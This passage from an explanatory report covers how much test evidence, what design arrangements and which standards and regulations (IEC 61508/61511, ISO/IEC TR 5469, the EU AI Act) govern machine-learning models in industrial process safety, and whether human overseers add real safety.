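By the statistical rule of three, engineers need about 1,500 cases without a failure to show that a model's failure rate is under 0.2 percent (a figure unrelated to the shutdown threshold above). If the model fails once, they need about 2,400 cases in total.

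Only real hazards of the relevant kind count as evidence that a model can detect them. Years of quiet operation show that a model seldom raises false alarms, but not that it would catch a cooling failure. Each failure counts as one case, however many readings it produces. If cooling fails once in ten years, one plant would take 15,000 years to supply 1,500 cases, and 1,000 similar plants would take 15 years.

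Companies make more modest claims for operators and shutdowns, and these claims need much less evidence. About 29 realistic simulator exercises without a failure are enough to show that operators miss fewer than one hazard in ten. About 300 tests without a failure show that a shutdown fails less than one time in 100, and technicians can reach that number by testing many identical sensors and valves. A model may well be more reliable than the operator, but the company would have trouble proving it.

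Simulated accidents can give the model more cases too. However, ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, caution in their technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 that failure statistics hold only if the test data are similar enough to the data in real use. The report suggests testing rare but severe events more often than they occur, in proportion to their risk. Its full text is in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

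Retraining also weakens the evidence, because engineers tested the earlier version of the model. Strictly, the count of failure-free cases restarts at zero after each retraining, so a company that retrains every month to limit drift may never collect 1,500 real cases for any one version.

### What a second check adds

Suppose a model misses 1 percent of hazards, and an operator who judges independently misses 10 percent of those. Then only 0.1 percent of hazards get past both. But automation bias can undo most of this benefit. If the operator simply follows the model in a fraction $f$ of its misses, and otherwise misses a fraction $q$, the share that gets through is

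$$0.01\times\bigl[f+(1-f)\,q\bigr].$$

With $f=0.8$ and $q=0.1$, the result is 0.82 percent. The operator now catches less than a fifth of the model's misses instead of nine-tenths.

| Share of the model's misses where the operator follows it (percent) | Operator's own miss rate (percent) | Hazards that get through (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 80 | 10 | 0.82 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.46 |

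Making the operator ten times better at her own diagnosis barely helps if she still follows the model 80 percent of the time. Cutting that to 40 percent removes nearly half of the remaining danger. A company would therefore gain more by giving her a separate gauge and time to read it than by giving her more training in diagnosis alone.

By the same arithmetic, an operator and a model that judge independently miss 0.1 percent of hazards if either can stop the plant, but 10.9 percent if both must agree, because then a miss by either one keeps the plant running. Letting either act causes more false alarms, so a company might let the model take only a less disruptive first step, such as reducing the feed. Neither the operator nor the model should be able to block the safety instrumented system.

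### Designs that divide the work

In the simplest arrangement, the model advises and the operator acts. In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), who work on safety at the Norwegian oil company Equinor, give the example of software that diagnoses a plant's condition during an alarm flood. They want AI to fit into the plant's existing system of safety barriers, which should be as independent of one another as practicable.

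When an operator has no time to check a model's advice, that advice is effectively the decision. If checking takes eight minutes and she has seven and a half, she can only accept the advice or ignore it. Even with enough time to check, she may follow the model's advice when it is wrong.

Another design lets the model act by itself, but only within fixed limits that a simpler system enforces. In the simulated formaldehyde plant, for example, a readable causal model set a range for a neural network's suggestions. The limits are hard to choose, because they must be narrow enough to protect the plant but not so narrow that the model ends up imitating the limiter, which, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, leaves little point in having the model.

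A limit on the current reading can also come too late, because a process keeps moving after the controls change. Suppose emergency cooling takes four minutes to stop the temperature rising in the hypothetical vessel that bursts at 200 °C. If the temperature is rising by 2 °C a minute, cooling that starts at 180 °C will stop it at 188 °C. At 6 °C a minute, the vessel would reach 204 °C, so it would burst. A better rule starts the cooling when

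$$T+4r\ge 200-m,$$

where $T$ is the temperature, $r$ is its rise per minute and $m$ is a safety margin. Engineers call more general versions of this rule barrier functions. They have to assume a bad case for how the process will behave, so the rule sometimes restricts the model when there is no danger.

A third option is for the model to hand the decision to a person when its inputs are unfamiliar. This requires a detector for such inputs, and checking each reading against its usual range is often not enough. A temperature of 155 °C and a low coolant flow may each be normal, even though the two have never occurred together. The model's confidence score is not a safe way to detect unfamiliar inputs either. As with the drift detectors described earlier, a detector sensitive enough to catch most unfamiliar cases may also interrupt the operator for many ordinary ones.

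Even a correct hand-over to a human operator can come too late. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable speed readings, leaving the pilots to fly by hand at night. They misread the situation and stalled the aircraft, which hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later. All 228 people on board died. Although the autopilot was not a learned model, a learned model that hands over control only when its inputs fail would put an operator in much the same position.

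Engineers can plan for a hand-over from the model to the operator by working backwards from the shutdown limit. The hypothetical vessel normally runs at 150 °C and shuts down automatically at 180 °C. If its temperature rises by 2 °C a minute and the operator needs ten minutes to understand the situation and act, the model has to hand over by 160 °C. The detector therefore has at most five minutes to recognise the trouble. If it can't do so reliably, the plan should not depend on a hand-over.

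Finally, a simpler, non-AI controller can take over. It might hold the temperature less efficiently than the model, but engineers have already tested how it behaves. It avoids the worst problem of handing over to a human, who needs time to understand the situation, but it still relies on a detector to trigger the switch in time. The model may also have left the process in a state the simpler controller can't recover from, such as with the coolant tank nearly empty. A controller that rarely runs can develop faults that nobody notices, so technicians have to test it regularly.

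Some designers add more models and take a majority vote. If three models each miss 1 percent of hazards independently, the majority will miss only about 0.03 percent. But if all three learned from records that include no power cuts, they may all miss an accident caused by one. ISO/IEC TR 5469 therefore recommends combining redundancy with diversity, such as different development teams, training data and sensors.

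### What safety agencies and standards bodies advise

In guidance from December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, partly because these models can produce plausible but false information. The agencies' examples of AI in local controllers include keeping equipment in a known safe state, so they do not reject all machine learning near safety functions.

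In guidance that has no legal force, the agencies ask owners to set thresholds for switching a plant from AI back to ordinary automation or manual control, and to make sure the plant can make that switch. They would limit how far AI controls equipment without a person involved, but they also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. They recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration readings or their own senses. They encourage companies to explore tools that explain AI output, but say it is an open question whether these are adequate for industrial control.

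Functional safety is safety that depends on equipment responding correctly. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and IEC 61511 adapts it for the process industries, such as chemical plants and refineries. IEC 61511 did not change in substance in 2026, and the document set sold under that date (IEC, 2026) still contains the 2016 edition of the main standard with a 2017 amendment.

IEC 61511 limits how much risk reduction engineers can claim for a model in a plant's ordinary control system. According to O'Reilly's *The 2016 Version of IEC 61511*, they can claim at most one layer of protection in that system if a failure of the system could start the accident, and at most two otherwise. A model that misses 1 percent of hazards in tests would get no more credit than one that misses 10 percent, because of the tenfold cap on risk reduction described earlier.

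IEC 61508 is due for a larger revision. The current edition dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the next. The revision draws on the three classes of AI in ISO/IEC TR 5469:

- Class I is AI that engineers can develop and check under existing safety standards.
- Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify.
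- Class III has no known methods that would reduce the risk enough, as of 2024.

A simple linear model can fall into Class I if engineers set its parameters by hand and can justify each one. According to the report, deep-learning models more probably fall into Class II or III. Simple models therefore have an easier route into safety systems, regardless of accuracy. Class III AI has no accepted route unless designers isolate it so that it can't affect the safety function.

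According to the draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the new edition will cover Class I software, and Class II software if it also meets a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. BSI's draft of the software part also mentions Class III but doesn't make clear what would apply to it. The companion specification was also unfinished in spring 2026. ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* then listed its third part, which covers examples, as a committee draft.

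The draft of IEC 61508 states that a person can be part of a safety system but does not cover human-factor requirements in detail. Meeting the standard is therefore not enough to show that operators can do what the design requires of them.

Nuclear regulators take an approach similar to that of the standards bodies. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American regulators advise developers to start from existing safety engineering principles. They say the care an application needs depends on the consequences if the AI fails and how far it acts without a person.

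### The European Union's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Companies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

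These duties were due to apply to critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Those intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

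The infrastructure category covers road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Chemical plants as such are not listed, though an AI safety component in a plant's pressure equipment could come under the product rules. Within the listed sectors, the duty applies only to safety components, which the July amendment defines as components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the resulting scope as narrow.

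Most of the forecasting systems discussed so far would probably not qualify. The table gives examples from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, which accompanies draft guidelines.

| Not high-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|
| Forecasting energy demand to optimise a grid | Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown |
| Forecasting grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | Predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water |
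| Warning a control centre of a possible outage | Linking live water levels to the management of locks for road traffic |

The European Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast can affect grid stability and so disrupt the electricity supply, but finds no direct link between the forecasting system and potential harm. It leaves out the outage warning partly because a false warning would not cause an outage. That reason applies to false alarms but not to outages the system fails to predict, which could matter a great deal once operators rely on the warnings.

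The Commission also justifies exempting some systems by saying that they only add to the information an operator uses to make a decision. Article 14 therefore does not require anyone to show that the operator can oversee these systems effectively. The exemption is reasonable where separate safety functions would prevent harm even if the operator and the model both failed, but less so where the operator is the main safeguard.

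### Does a human overseer add safety or only take the blame?

Critics object that a company can name a human overseer to protect itself without making anyone safer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame when the whole system fails, despite having had little control over it. One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447.

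In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Green also argued that requiring such oversight can make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. Ringstad and colleagues see a similar problem in industry, where many approaches to AI risk treat the human as the ultimate barrier and assume that effective oversight is possible.

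The objection is strong when the overseer lacks time, separate evidence or the authority to stop the plant. It does not rule out all oversight, because companies can test whether oversight works. Green proposes requiring government agencies to provide evidence that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

A plant could use a simulator to test whether operators catch a model's failures. Trainers would make the model fail at unexpected moments, sometimes by missing a hazard and sometimes by raising a false alarm. They would record how many failures the operators caught and whether they acted in time. If operators caught 29 missed hazards in a row, the rule of three would give 95 percent confidence that they catch at least nine in ten under those conditions. The trainers would also have to include many cases in which the model is right, because operators could otherwise pass by distrusting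 it every time.

Airports already run a version of this test during normal work. Software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage and records whether the screeners notice them.

Such tests can still overestimate how well overseers catch failures. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for targets in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. Real model failures in a plant may be rarer still, so an operator who catches 29 in a week of exercises may do worse after a year with few failures. Unannounced tests spread over many months would give a more realistic figure.

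The company also has to check whether operators feel free to act on what they see. An operator who expects a reprimand for an unnecessary $200,000 shutdown may hesitate in the plant, even after passing every simulator exercise. If operators miss too many failures or catch them too late, the plant needs another independent barrier, regardless of who is formally responsible for oversight.
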